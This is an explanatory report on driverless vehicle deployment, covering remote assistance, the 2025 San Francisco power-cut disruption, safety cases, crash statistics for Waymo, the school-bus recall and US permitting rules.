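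When Aurora began hauling freight without a driver in Texas in spring 2025, an observer sat in the back of the cab. Within weeks the truck maker PACCAR pushed for the observer to sit behind the wheel because the truck still contained prototype parts, and Aurora made the change, according to ABC15's *Aurora ready to roll out driverless trucks in Phoenix*.

Aurora said that the change did not reflect any safety or technical problem, and that the observer only monitored the trip and helped with breakdowns. *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* (Lockridge, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying the observer "could be in any seat". If so, the software was just as responsible for the driving as before. But an outsider who counts "driverless miles" has to take the company's word that the person behind the wheel never touched it.

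In July 2026 Aurora launched a second generation of lorries, based on a different manufacturer's model, with nobody in the front seats. A roadside-assistance worker may ride in the back on some trips. PACCAR and Volvo had still not fully approved running their lorries without an observer, according to FreightWaves' *Aurora races toward scale with new driverless hardware*, so suppliers rather than a regulator were deciding when those cabs could be empty.

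| Programme | With staff aboard | Without a supervisor aboard | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuro, Lucid and Uber, Bay Area | Tests from December 2025 | Tests from 24 November 2026 | Employee rides next; public launch planned for early 2027 |
| Motional, Las Vegas | Public rides from March 2026 | Public rides from 2 December 2026 | Limited districts and pick-up points |
| Tesla, Austin | Public rides from June 2025, with a monitor in the passenger seat | Tests from December 2025; public rides from January 2026 | Austin apparently without monitors; Dallas added in November 2026 |
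| Aurora, southern US | Observer behind the wheel from mid-2025 | Freight from spring 2025; empty front seats from July 2026 | Some manufacturers still want an observer |

### Widening the ODD after launch

The first driverless service usually covers a small part of what the company hopes to offer. Aurora started with daytime trips between Dallas and Houston. Jacobs describes in *Driverless freight hits a new milestone with Aurora's 1,000-mile route* how later software releases added night driving, then the route west to El Paso, then the more varied terrain and climate on the way to Phoenix. According to Lockridge, Aurora checked both night driving and new routes using its safety case, the written argument that its lorries are safe enough.

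Each kind of expansion needs its own checks.

| What grows | Example | What the operator should check |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Nuro plans to add Bay Area cities in 2027 | Local signs and junctions, places to stop, training for local emergency crews |
| Hours | Aurora added night driving | How far the sensors reach in the dark; staffing at night |
| Road type | Waymo added freeways in 2025 | Stopping distance at speed; lane closures |
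| Weather | Aurora added new climate zones | Sensor range and grip in the new conditions |
| Fleet size | Waymo grew from about 3,000 cars in February 2026 to 4,000 by December | Remote assistants, recovery crews, effects on traffic |

A company should preferably change one of these at a time. If it adds freeways and rain in the same month and the cars start braking too late, its engineers will have trouble telling which change is responsible.

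California requires a company testing driverless vehicles to submit a new application before it adds road types, areas or hours, lifts a restriction, or raises the top speed by more than 15 mph. For most passenger cars, the company must first have driven 25,000 miles with safety drivers across its operating conditions. It must also report the previous year's system failures, collisions and braking events.

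A large company can easily meet the mileage requirement. A hundred cars that each drive 100 miles a day would cover it in two and a half days. The speed threshold is also lenient, because an increase from 35 to 50 mph does not exceed it, even though the braking distance doubles. The list does not include new software.

Lorries face a higher requirement. *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* (Popa, 2026) reports that Aurora and Kodiak got the state's first permits to test automated lorries in August 2026, days after the Teamsters union sued to have the rules repealed. Before removing the driver, each company must complete 500,000 supervised miles, at least 100,000 of them in California. Aurora had driven nearly 440,000 miles without a driver elsewhere by the end of June, but it must still start with supervised testing in California.

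Operators want fewer checks of this kind. California's utilities commission asks new robotaxi services to attest to 30 days of road experience, and it was considering whether to ask again when a service changes its ODD. Waymo (2026) replied that a company already operating on the state's roads has shown that experience. This argument is persuasive for a few extra streets but much less so for freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones despite years of experience in cities.

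### What a remote assistant sees and does

In February 2026 US Senator Edward Markey asked seven developers how they support their vehicles remotely. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) says Aurora's remote assistants advise its lorries much as dispatchers advise human drivers. The assistants can't steer, brake or accelerate, and the lorry follows a suggestion only if it finds a safe way to do so.

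In an example from Motional's reply, a car meets unusual traffic controls near a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote assistant its view of the scene and a proposed plan. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car then checks its surroundings again before it moves. The assistant sees through the car's exterior cameras and sensors but cannot see or hear inside the cabin.

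Motional says that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of these interactions in 2022 and about 6% now. This shows that its cars have become better at passing obstacles, but because these figures are shares, the total number of interactions could still have risen.

Waymo's remote assistants work from a common pool rather than watching particular cars. They answer a request within seconds, then move on to the next car. Requests range from checking whether the cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. Waymo says its cars resolve most of the situations that trigger requests before an assistant responds. A separate team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police.

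Tesla gives its remote operators more control than the others do. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards and, as a last resort, drive it directly at up to 10 mph. That is remote driving under both SAE's definition and California's. An operator can get a stranded car out of a junction without waiting for a crew, but the driving then depends on the radio link.

Waymo has a tool that comes close to remote driving. If a car has stopped beside the shoulder of a fast road, a remote assistant can prompt it to creep onto the shoulder at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles. When Waymo described the tool in February 2026, it had never been used outside training.

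All seven companies told Senator Edward J. Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice from remote assistants. But his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*, citing an NTSB investigation, reports that a remote assistant gave a Waymo car wrong information and the car then passed a school bus with its stop sign extended.

The car's ability to reject a remote assistant's advice works best against hazards the car can detect itself. If the assistant suggests a path and a cyclist is approaching, the car can wait. This safeguard works much less well when the car has requested help because it can't interpret the scene. For example, a car that can't determine whether a stop sign applies has little basis for rejecting the assistant's answer.

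Koopman (2026), in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, argues that the question is whether the robotaxi and the remote assistant are acceptably safe together. That seems right whether the remote worker is called an assistant or a driver, because a wrong answer from that person can cause a crash if the car accepts it, just as a software fault can.

### When the link slows or fails

Latency is the time a signal takes to travel between the car and the office. How much it matters depends on what the person in the office is doing.

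| Company | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 on average; 500 at worst |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from overseas |
| Nuro | 200 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back |
| Zoox | 333 at worst |
| Aurora, Tesla | Not disclosed |

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels almost 9 metres at 65 mph but only 1.3 metres at 10 mph, so Tesla's speed limit for remote driving makes sense.

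The senator's report also treats Waymo's slower overseas link as a safety problem. An extra tenth of a second matters little when an assistant is advising a stationary car, because the assistant needs several seconds to look and decide. A greater danger is that the scene changes during those seconds, so the car has to check again before it moves. Local knowledge may matter more than latency, since about half of Waymo's assistants work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences, and the rules of the road there differ from those where the cars drive.

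A vehicle that loses its link must operate without remote help. Motional's cars perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre and stop. Aurora's lorries pull off the freeway if nobody answers a request. Tesla's cars check the quality of the connection before they accept direct control. Each response is reasonable for one vehicle, but a network failure could stop every car in a district at once.

### What California requires of remote support

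The state's 2026 rules separate advising a car from driving it.

| | Remote assistant | Remote driver |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Gives information or revised goals; can tell the ADS to fall back to a safe stop | Steers, brakes or accelerates in real time |
| Individual state permit | No | Yes |
| Driving licence | A valid licence | A valid licence for the past three years, with the same limits on violations and crashes as a safety driver |
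| Training | Certification for each type of request | Certification for each type of driving task |
| Fatigue | No specific requirement | The company must describe how it will prevent fatigue |

Both must be able to bring the car to a controlled stop in its path and to follow instructions from emergency crews.

No fatigue rule covers assistants, so companies set their own schedules, which differ a lot. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, a shuttle developer, uses shifts of under eight hours and requires a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes of work. A tired assistant can still misread a school bus, although answering a steady stream of questions may make it easier to stay alert than watching an uneventful road as a safety driver does.

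The company must monitor each driverless test car continuously over a redundant communications network and describe what the car will do if the link fails. In its safety case, the company must give the average and maximum latency between the car and the remote assistant, and explain how it tested the system under those delays. The rule sets no limit on latency and no ratio of assistants to cars, but it requires the company to describe how it decides how many assistants it needs.

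Emergency officials get firmer guarantees. Since 1 July 2026, companies applying to test cars and other light vehicles without a driver have had to give officials a dedicated phone line, answered within 30 seconds by staff who know the vehicle's situation. An official beside the vehicle must also be able to reach someone within 30 seconds through its two-way voice device. If officials send a message to clear an area, the company must direct its fleet to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

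These limits are easy to test when few calls come in, but much harder to meet in a disaster, when many officials may call about many cars.

### The San Francisco power cut

Fortune (2025) reported that a substation fire on 20 December 2025 cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Many traffic signals went dark.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, though they sometimes send a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced these checks out of caution when its service was small, and they had worked in smaller outages.

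According to Waymo's filing to the utilities commission, the first signals failed around noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable difficulty. Around 5 pm the cars' requests for help rose far above normal, and the remote assistants fell behind. Some cars sat at junctions waiting for an answer, which made the congestion worse. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm and sent cars to park or return to their depots.

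Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the commission's definition of a car unable to proceed without outside help. More than 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, so staff had to retrieve fewer than 64 cars. Emergency crews moved two themselves. Waymo cautions that the 1,593 stops include some with other causes, such as ordinary traffic.

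The DMV's count of "vehicle immobilizations" would have excluded most of these stops because nobody had to retrieve the car. If a car blocks a junction for ten minutes until remote support responds and then drives on, the stop is not counted, even though it would have delayed an ambulance behind it by ten minutes.

The cars also blocked one another. According to a comment from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, staff may need to free particular cars first to clear such a jam. That is hard if the system treats each car's request separately.

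### How many assistants are enough?

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help, so outsiders can't check their staffing. Waymo argues that the raw number is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That may be true, but outsiders need the number at busy times to judge whether enough people are on duty.

An invented example shows how quickly a pool of assistants can fall behind. Suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road. Each needs an answer from a person twice in every hour of driving, and each answer takes 30 seconds. The average number of busy assistants is

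1,000 × 2 × 30 ÷ 3,600 ≈ 17

The company has 25 remote assistants on duty, or one for every 40 cars. Waymo reported about 70 for its fleet of over 3,000, a similar ratio. If requests arrive at random, a standard queueing formula gives only about a 4% chance that a car has to wait for a free assistant.

Now the power fails in a district with 300 of the cars. Each reaches a dark signal every three minutes of driving and asks for confirmation at half of them, which adds ten requests an hour. The company's cars would now make

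300 × 12 + 700 × 2 = 5,000 requests an hour

The 25 assistants can answer only 3,000 requests an hour. The queue grows until so many cars are waiting that new requests slow to that rate, which happens when an answer takes five minutes on average. At that point, half of the 300 cars in the dark district are standing still at any moment. So are 100 of the other 700 cars, which are on streets where the signals work but share the same assistants.

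The company would need at least 42 assistants to keep up, and more to keep waits short. It couldn't train them that evening; Motional's training, for example, takes about 60 days.

Reducing the number of requests works faster. If the cars request help at one in ten dark signals instead of one in two, the total falls to 2,600 an hour and the original 25 assistants can cope. Waymo's main remedy was to reduce requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out so that cars there request help less often, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

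Dropping a confirmation removes a chance for a person to catch a mistake. Before making the change, the company should check how often assistants told a car to wait at a dark signal when the car would otherwise have gone. If that almost never happened, the confirmations were adding delay and very little safety.

Sending fewer requests to remote support would not help cars that have lost contact with it. The December outage also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), although Waymo attributed its delays to the backlog of requests. Using two mobile networks does not protect a fleet if the same power cut disables both.

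Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Koopman wants regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could cope with an earthquake. A company could test part of this by disconnecting a group of test cars without warning, with safety drivers aboard, and recording how many stop where they would block a fire engine.

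## The safety case and what test miles can prove

Someone has to decide whether a company's test results are good enough for its cars to carry the public. Companies set out their reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use.

The safety case is older than automated driving. Lieu (2021) lists its use in the oil industry after the 1990 report on the Piper Alpha platform disaster, and later in railways, medical devices and nuclear power.

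### Building a small one

The maker of the imaginary city robotaxi, whose ODD includes rain of up to 8 mm an hour, might start by claiming that fifty cars running software release 12 pose no unreasonable risk to passengers or other road users within this ODD. If the company switches to release 13, runs a thousand cars or adds freeways, it can't assume that its argument for that claim still holds.

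Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the maker splits it up.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | A doubt that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The car drives competently within the ODD | Simulation, closed-course tests, supervised road tests | The tests include very little heavy rain |
| It detects that it is leaving the ODD and stops safely | Trials in fog and on flooded roads | The car overestimates visibility by 15% |
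| It can still stop after any single failure | Tests that disable one part at a time | Both steering motors share a fuse box |
| Remote assistants give correct answers in time | Records of errors and response times | The records come from quiet evenings |
| The company finds and fixes problems after launch | Incident reports and audits | Nobody reports mistakes that cause no crash |

The maker keeps splitting each claim until it reaches something it can test, such as "in rain, the car detects a pedestrian in time to stop". At 40 km/h, the top speed this ODD allows in rain, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 3.5 m/s² needs about 23 metres to stop. Suppose the maker runs 200 trials on a wet closed course, and the car detects a dummy at least 30 metres away every time.

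A reviewer may doubt the evidence from pedestrian-detection trials in rain if every trial took place in daylight, with a dummy in a pale coat. Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The company can respond by repeating the trials at night with a dark coat. If the car then detects the dummy at only 20 metres, the company has to improve the sensors, lower the car's speed limit for rainy nights, or take rainy nights out of the ODD and keep the cars off the road then.

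Aurora has published an outline of its safety case. The top claim is that its vehicles are "acceptably safe to operate on public roads". Five sub-claims support this: the vehicle is proficient, it is fail-safe, the company keeps improving it, it is resilient to misuse and unavoidable events, and the company is trustworthy. Aurora's *Safety case framework development and tailoring* explains that test results aren't enough to support these claims. The company also needs evidence about its processes, such as internal audits confirming that staff follow them.

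### What the standards ask about the ODD

Three voluntary documents shape most safety cases for automated vehicles.

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is the standard most directly about the safety case. It lists topics that the argument should address and common mistakes to avoid, and it requires an assessment by someone independent of the team that wrote the case. It sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular road test. Under the standard, the maker should define the ODD, argue that the definition is complete enough, and explain how the vehicle detects and handles leaving it. The standard also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that would show after launch that a claim is no longer true.

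ISO 21448, the standard on "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), deals with harm that occurs even though nothing has broken. The Cruise robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian, for example, misread a collision while all its equipment was working.

The standard divides scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. The developer needs to fix known hazardous scenarios and test the fixes, and to search for unknown hazardous ones through varied road driving, randomised simulation and reports from cars in service. For example, an unusual pattern of flashing lights on a bus might cause the car to drive past it. This hazardous scenario is unknown until someone sees it happen. The developer can then change the software and test it with that pattern. The developer cannot count the unknown scenarios, but can track how often new ones turn up.

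Under ISO 21448, the ODD is part of the description of what the system should do, and restricting it is one of the accepted ways to reduce risk. Guidance from the University of York makes it an explicit claim in the safety case that the developer understands the system's technical limits well enough to restrict the ODD further if necessary.

ISO/TS 5083 is the broadest and newest of the three documents. It covers the design, verification and validation of Level 3 and Level 4 systems, and connects ISO 21448 with the standards on electronic faults and cybersecurity. Developers use the ODD to work out which capabilities the vehicle needs and which scenarios to test. The system must also recognise when it is reaching the ODD's limits. As a technical specification, ISO/TS 5083 ranks below a full ISO standard.

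None of the three gives a number for "unreasonable risk". The company has to choose one and defend it.

### How Waymo and Aurora decide

Waymo approves each combination of software, hardware and vehicle for particular places and a particular scale of service. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes twelve criteria for that decision.

| What Waymo examines | Criteria |
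|---|---|
| Engineering | System safety; cybersecurity; verification of requirements |
| Driving | Collision avoidance; predicted collision rate; improper stops and strandings; traffic rules; behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists; situations likely to cause severe injury |
| Handling of problems | Worst-case review of bugs; risk management; monitoring of cars in service |

In the collision-avoidance tests, another road user creates a conflict, for instance by running a red light. Waymo compares the outcome with how its model of an unimpaired human who is watching the conflict would have done. It grades groups of similar scenarios on how often collisions happen and how badly people would be hurt, and each group has its own passing score. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the model is a careful driver because Waymo does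 not want to compare its cars only with people at their worst.

A closed course lets staff stage events too dangerous for a street, and a simulator can then vary the speeds and distances thousands of times. The simulated results are useful only if the simulator matches the real car, so a company should run some of the same events on the course and in the simulator. In one simulation study, Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. According to Waymo, the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

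Comparing an automated car's response with a model driver's can leave out how each would have approached the hazard, as a collision in January 2026 shows. A child ran into the road from between vehicles near a school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, causing minor injuries. Waymo said a fully attentive human in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). That is a large difference, but the comparison takes the car's speed and position as given. A careful driver who saw children, a crossing guard and a line of parents' cars might already have been going slower. NHTSA is investigating that part of the car's behaviour.

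Waymo predicts its collision rate by combining real crashes and near misses with simulations of how other events would have ended. It compares the total with a human benchmark at each level of severity.

Each criterion has an owner, who writes a report on the new release. A steering committee of senior staff turns the reports into a recommendation, and Waymo's Safety Board makes the decision. The board can also approve a release with limits, such as leaving denser fog out of the ODD, capping the fleet's total mileage, giving fewer of those miles to a city with worse weather, or starting with part of the fleet. Favarò and colleagues say that no criterion automatically outranks the others, although a single event has blocked a deployment before.

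Waymo's *Safe to deploy* (2025) claims to give more detail about safety processes than any automated-vehicle company had published before, but it omits the numerical targets for its criteria. Favarò and colleagues argue that industry and regulators first need to agree on what to measure. That is a fair reason not to propose an industry-wide limit, but a weaker reason to keep Waymo's own targets private. Without them, outsiders who understand the process for rejecting a release still can't tell what result would lead Waymo to reject one.

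Aurora made a more checkable promise not to launch driverless lorries until it had "closed" its safety case, meaning that it had enough evidence for every claim. At the end of October 2024 it reported that the case was 97% closed, and it hauled its first driverless loads the next spring. The percentage is useful for tracking progress but is a poor measure of risk, since the last 3% of the work may include the hardest claims.

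### What crash-free miles can show

Road miles are the evidence that the public hears about most. Suppose a car crashes with probability p in each mile, independently of other miles. The chance that it drives n miles without a crash is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest crash rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works for any repeated trial. In the earlier example, 200 successful trials with a dummy could still mean a failure rate as high as 3/200, or about one failure in 67.

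In 2016 the research organisation RAND applied the same reasoning to road deaths. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, started from the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles:

3 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

To show with 95% confidence that its automated cars have a death rate no higher than that of human drivers, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. To measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take 400 years and involve about 96 deaths. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe enough by test driving alone before release.

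California's minimum of 50,000 test miles for most vehicles is more than 5,000 times smaller. If a company drives them all without a crash, the rule of three gives

3 ÷ 50,000 = one crash per 16,700 miles

as the upper limit. Human-driven vehicles in the United States are in a police-reported crash about once every 300,000 miles, going by national figures that Waymo cites. The clean record is therefore compatible with a car that crashes 18 times as often as people do. A car five times as crash-prone as the average would still have a 44% chance of completing the 50,000 miles without one.

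Even this result overstates the car's safety, because a safety driver was supervising it and the miles measure the driver and the software together. To assess the software alone, the company has to replay each takeover in a simulator and estimate what would have happened had the driver not intervened. The calculation also treats all miles as alike. If only 1% of them were in rain of 6 to 8 mm an hour, the evidence for that part of the ODD is 500 miles, and the limit is one crash per 167 miles.

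A mileage minimum is much better at exposing common faults.

| The fault appears on average once every | Chance of seeing it in 50,000 miles | Chance of seeing it in 500,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 miles | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 50,000 miles | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 500,000 miles | 10% | 63% |
| 5 million miles | 1% | 10% |

The test-mileage requirement can keep crude systems off the road and give engineers some experience of real streets, but it can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, even for fairly minor crashes. California's 500,000-mile requirement for heavy lorries is a better filter, though that is still too few miles to give a useful estimate of the death rate.

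Companies can learn more from the same test miles by counting minor events. Waymo's 2020 paper *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* reports that 6.1 million supervised miles were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the rate of low-severity collisions. But scrapes and fatal crashes may have different causes, so a cautious car might avoid nearly every parking scrape and still fail to recognise a pedestrian lying in the road.

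### Waymo's crash record after release

A company with thousands of cars in service collects miles far faster than the hundred test cars in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo drove roughly 100 million driverless miles in the first half of 2026.

Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published the main peer-reviewed comparison in 2025, covering 56.7 million driverless miles. Of the 11 crash types they compared, injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were furthest below the human benchmark, by 96% (95% confidence interval: 87% to 99%). They found no crash type that was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

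Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles in five metropolitan areas, up to June 2026. The table converts Waymo's published rates into counts. The intervals are slightly too narrow because they leave out the uncertainty in the human benchmark.

| Outcome | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
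| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The comparison counts crashes regardless of fault and classifies each by the worst injury to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car. Waymo's crash data come from reports that NHTSA requires from every company running automated vehicles. The human figures come from police reports and traffic counts for the same counties, restricted to passenger vehicles on surface streets. Waymo's researchers give more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, because crowded districts have more crashes per mile.

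The human benchmark for injury crashes includes a correction for the 32% that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. This correction raises the human rate by nearly half, from about 2.56 to 3.77 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's rate is 0.67, which is 74% lower than even the uncorrected human rate. The other two outcomes have no correction.

The comparison matches Waymo's ODD well on location but incompletely on other conditions. The researchers had no hourly traffic data to adjust for time of day, and neither side of the comparison includes much snow. The comparison also excludes freeways, because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. The 82% figure is therefore not evidence about freeways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones in 2026.

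The reduction in injury crashes also varies by city. It is 90% in San Francisco and 65% in Los Angeles. Most of this difference comes from the human benchmark, which is 2.7 times higher in San Francisco. Waymo's own injury-crash rate is only about a fifth lower there than in Los Angeles. The benchmark is therefore the part of the results that most needs scrutiny.

Waymo's smallest improvement was in rear-end collisions. It had 88 with a reported injury, compared with 169 expected, and these make up almost half of its injury crashes. Software has limited ability to prevent a crash when the driver behind isn't looking, though a car that brakes unexpectedly makes such crashes more likely.

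A common complaint is that the human average includes drunk drivers and old cars. Waymo replies that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rate properly. Even if their injury-crash rate were half the average, Waymo's would still be 64% lower than theirs.

Insurance claims offer a partial check, because insurers count liability claims instead of police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study by the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo that covered 25.3 million Waymo miles. Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of recent models, which have better safety equipment. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) doesn't use mileage. It compares the mix of crash types for all companies that report driverless crashes to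 NHTSA with the mix for human drivers. This comparison can't show the overall crash rate, but the results are consistent with Waymo's large reductions in intersection and single-vehicle crashes.

One company's safety record does not carry over to another's. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared early driverless service in San Francisco with human ride-hail drivers. Per mile, Waymo's cars crashed less often than those drivers, while Cruise's crashed considerably more often.

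### Are there enough miles to judge deaths?

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to RAND's 275 million, but RAND's figure applies only if there are no deaths. In January 2025 a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles in San Francisco, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The Waymo was not at fault, but the human death rate includes people killed by someone else's mistake, so a fair comparison has to include this crash.

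With one death, the upper limit rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n. This increases the required distance from 275 million to 435 million miles, and a second death increases it to 578 million. At its early 2026 pace, Waymo would pass 435 million miles in spring 2027. But the national death rate would still be a poor benchmark for city streets, where traffic is slower and there are more pedestrians.

Waymo agrees that it doesn't yet have enough miles to show a statistically significant difference in fatal crashes, and it doesn't report those crashes separately. The figures for serious injuries are still encouraging. A system that had 3 serious crashes where human drivers would have had 58 probably also prevents deaths, unless its rare mistakes are unusually lethal, which the crash statistics can't yet rule out.

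### Objections to the evidence

Companies write their own safety cases, and the people who write them want the product to launch. Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo's safety-case team is independent of the people who developed and run the tests, and that another internal reviewer checks for bias. This should catch careless reasoning but is less likely to catch an assumption that the whole company shares, such as Boeing's belief that pilots would quickly recognise an erroneous MCAS activation. Outside assessors could help, provided they saw the numerical targets before the tests rather than a polished argument afterwards. They would still depend on the company for most of the data, and few would know the system as well as its engineers do.

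Software changes are a harder problem because the 271.3 million miles combine many releases, some of which Waymo retired long ago. Waymo pools them because dividing the miles would leave too few for firm conclusions, and points out that recent miles make up most of the total. It relies on the readiness review to judge each new release.

Waymo drives nearly 4 million miles a week, so a release that stayed on the whole fleet for six weeks would cover about 23 million miles. Human drivers would have roughly five serious crashes over that distance. If the release had none, Waymo could say with 95% confidence that it was better than the human benchmark, but by then the next release would be ready. Waymo's past record is better evidence that its process usually produces safe software than that the next release is safe.

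Analysts have also pointed out how rarely the worst crashes occur. Quartz (2026) reports their further point that Waymo's cars use only urban roads that the company has mapped in advance. The restriction to mapped roads is hardly a defect for the existing service, because a safety case is supposed to cover a particular ODD. It becomes a serious objection when a company uses the record from mapped city streets to support a launch on snowy country roads.

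A good average safety record can also hide a specific failure. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds a similar problem in European and UN rules, which use human driving as the baseline but don't make clear how a manufacturer should address anything beyond net accident statistics. Favarò and colleagues agree that averages aren't enough, and several of Waymo's criteria cover particular kinds of event. Encounters with school buses have tested whether such criteria work.

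### The school-bus recall

American drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo cars repeatedly drove past such buses in 2025. By late January 2026, the Austin school district had documented 23 violations, mostly with cameras on the buses, and schools in Atlanta had recorded nine since May 2025, according to Blad.

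Waymo finished updating its software on 17 November 2025 and filed a recall in December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reports at least four more school bus violations in Austin between the update and late January. The school district had asked Waymo to stop running its cars while school buses were operating, and Waymo refused.

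None of these incidents involved a collision, so none appears in the crash statistics. The law exists because a child may step out from in front of the bus, so Waymo could have had a perfect injury record around school buses and still have been relying on luck. The right measure of this fault is the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus, not the crash rate.

Evidence is plentiful by that measure, because Waymo says its cars meet thousands of school buses a week. If the number is 2,000, four weeks without a violation would show with 95% confidence that the cars fail less than once in 2,700 encounters. A company can therefore find out whether such a fix has worked without driving hundreds of millions of miles, as long as it counts the right events and decides beforehand how many failures would make it restrict the service.

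Waymo's criterion on traffic rules includes success rates per encounter, so it can account for failures to stop for school buses. Either the target was too lenient, the tests didn't include enough real buses, or the company accepted the remaining risk while it worked on a better fix. Outsiders can't tell which without seeing the targets. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that Waymo met Austin's school district in December to collect data on "various light patterns and conditions". This suggests that its earlier tests had not covered the lights on the district's buses well enough.

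One violation had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Better recognition software might have made the query unnecessary, but the same failure can recur as long as a person can overrule a correct stop. A safety case for the repair therefore has to cover the assistants' training and the pictures they see as well as the car.

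Waymo's best defence comes from the same incident. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed that bus. Waymo also says that human drivers in Austin had been committing more than 10,000 such violations a year, and that its own cars perform better around school buses than people do. That may well be true, but the totals don't prove it, because Waymo's two dozen violations came from a much smaller fleet. The comparison needs the number of times each group met a stopped school bus.

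The district was, in effect, asking for a temporary cut in the ODD, the same remedy Waymo later chose for flood-prone roads. A complete shutdown during school hours would have sent many passengers to human drivers, who also illegally pass stopped school buses. Keeping the cars off streets with a school bus stop only when a bus was due would have displaced far fewer passengers, and seems a reasonable precaution until the violations ended.

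On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The inquiry is not a finding against the company. The later incidents show that the update didn't eliminate the problem, but they don't show that it was useless, because Waymo's fleet was growing and its cars were meeting more buses. To judge how much the update helped, NHTSA needs the number of stopped buses that Waymo's cars met before and after 17 November 2025, and a separate count of the cases in which a remote assistant gave the wrong answer.

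## Permits and filings in the United States

No federal agency in the United States approves a vehicle's driving ability before release. Federal law regulates the vehicle as equipment, and each state decides who may operate it on its roads. NHTSA therefore had not tested Waymo's cars around school buses before release, and thousands of them were already carrying passengers when the agency opened its inquiry into Waymo's repair to how they drive around school buses.

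### Federal rules for equipment, state rules for operation

Carmakers have to meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover parts such as brakes, lights and airbags. The brake standard requires a car to stop from 100 km/h within 70 metres. The maker runs its own tests and certifies that the car complies, a system called self-certification. NHTSA doesn't approve the car before it goes on sale, but tests some models afterwards and can order a recall.

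None of these standards covers how well an ADS drives. One reason is that the law requires standards to be objective. Two laboratories can measure the same car's stopping distance and get the same result, but nobody has yet written an equally clear test for merging into heavy traffic.

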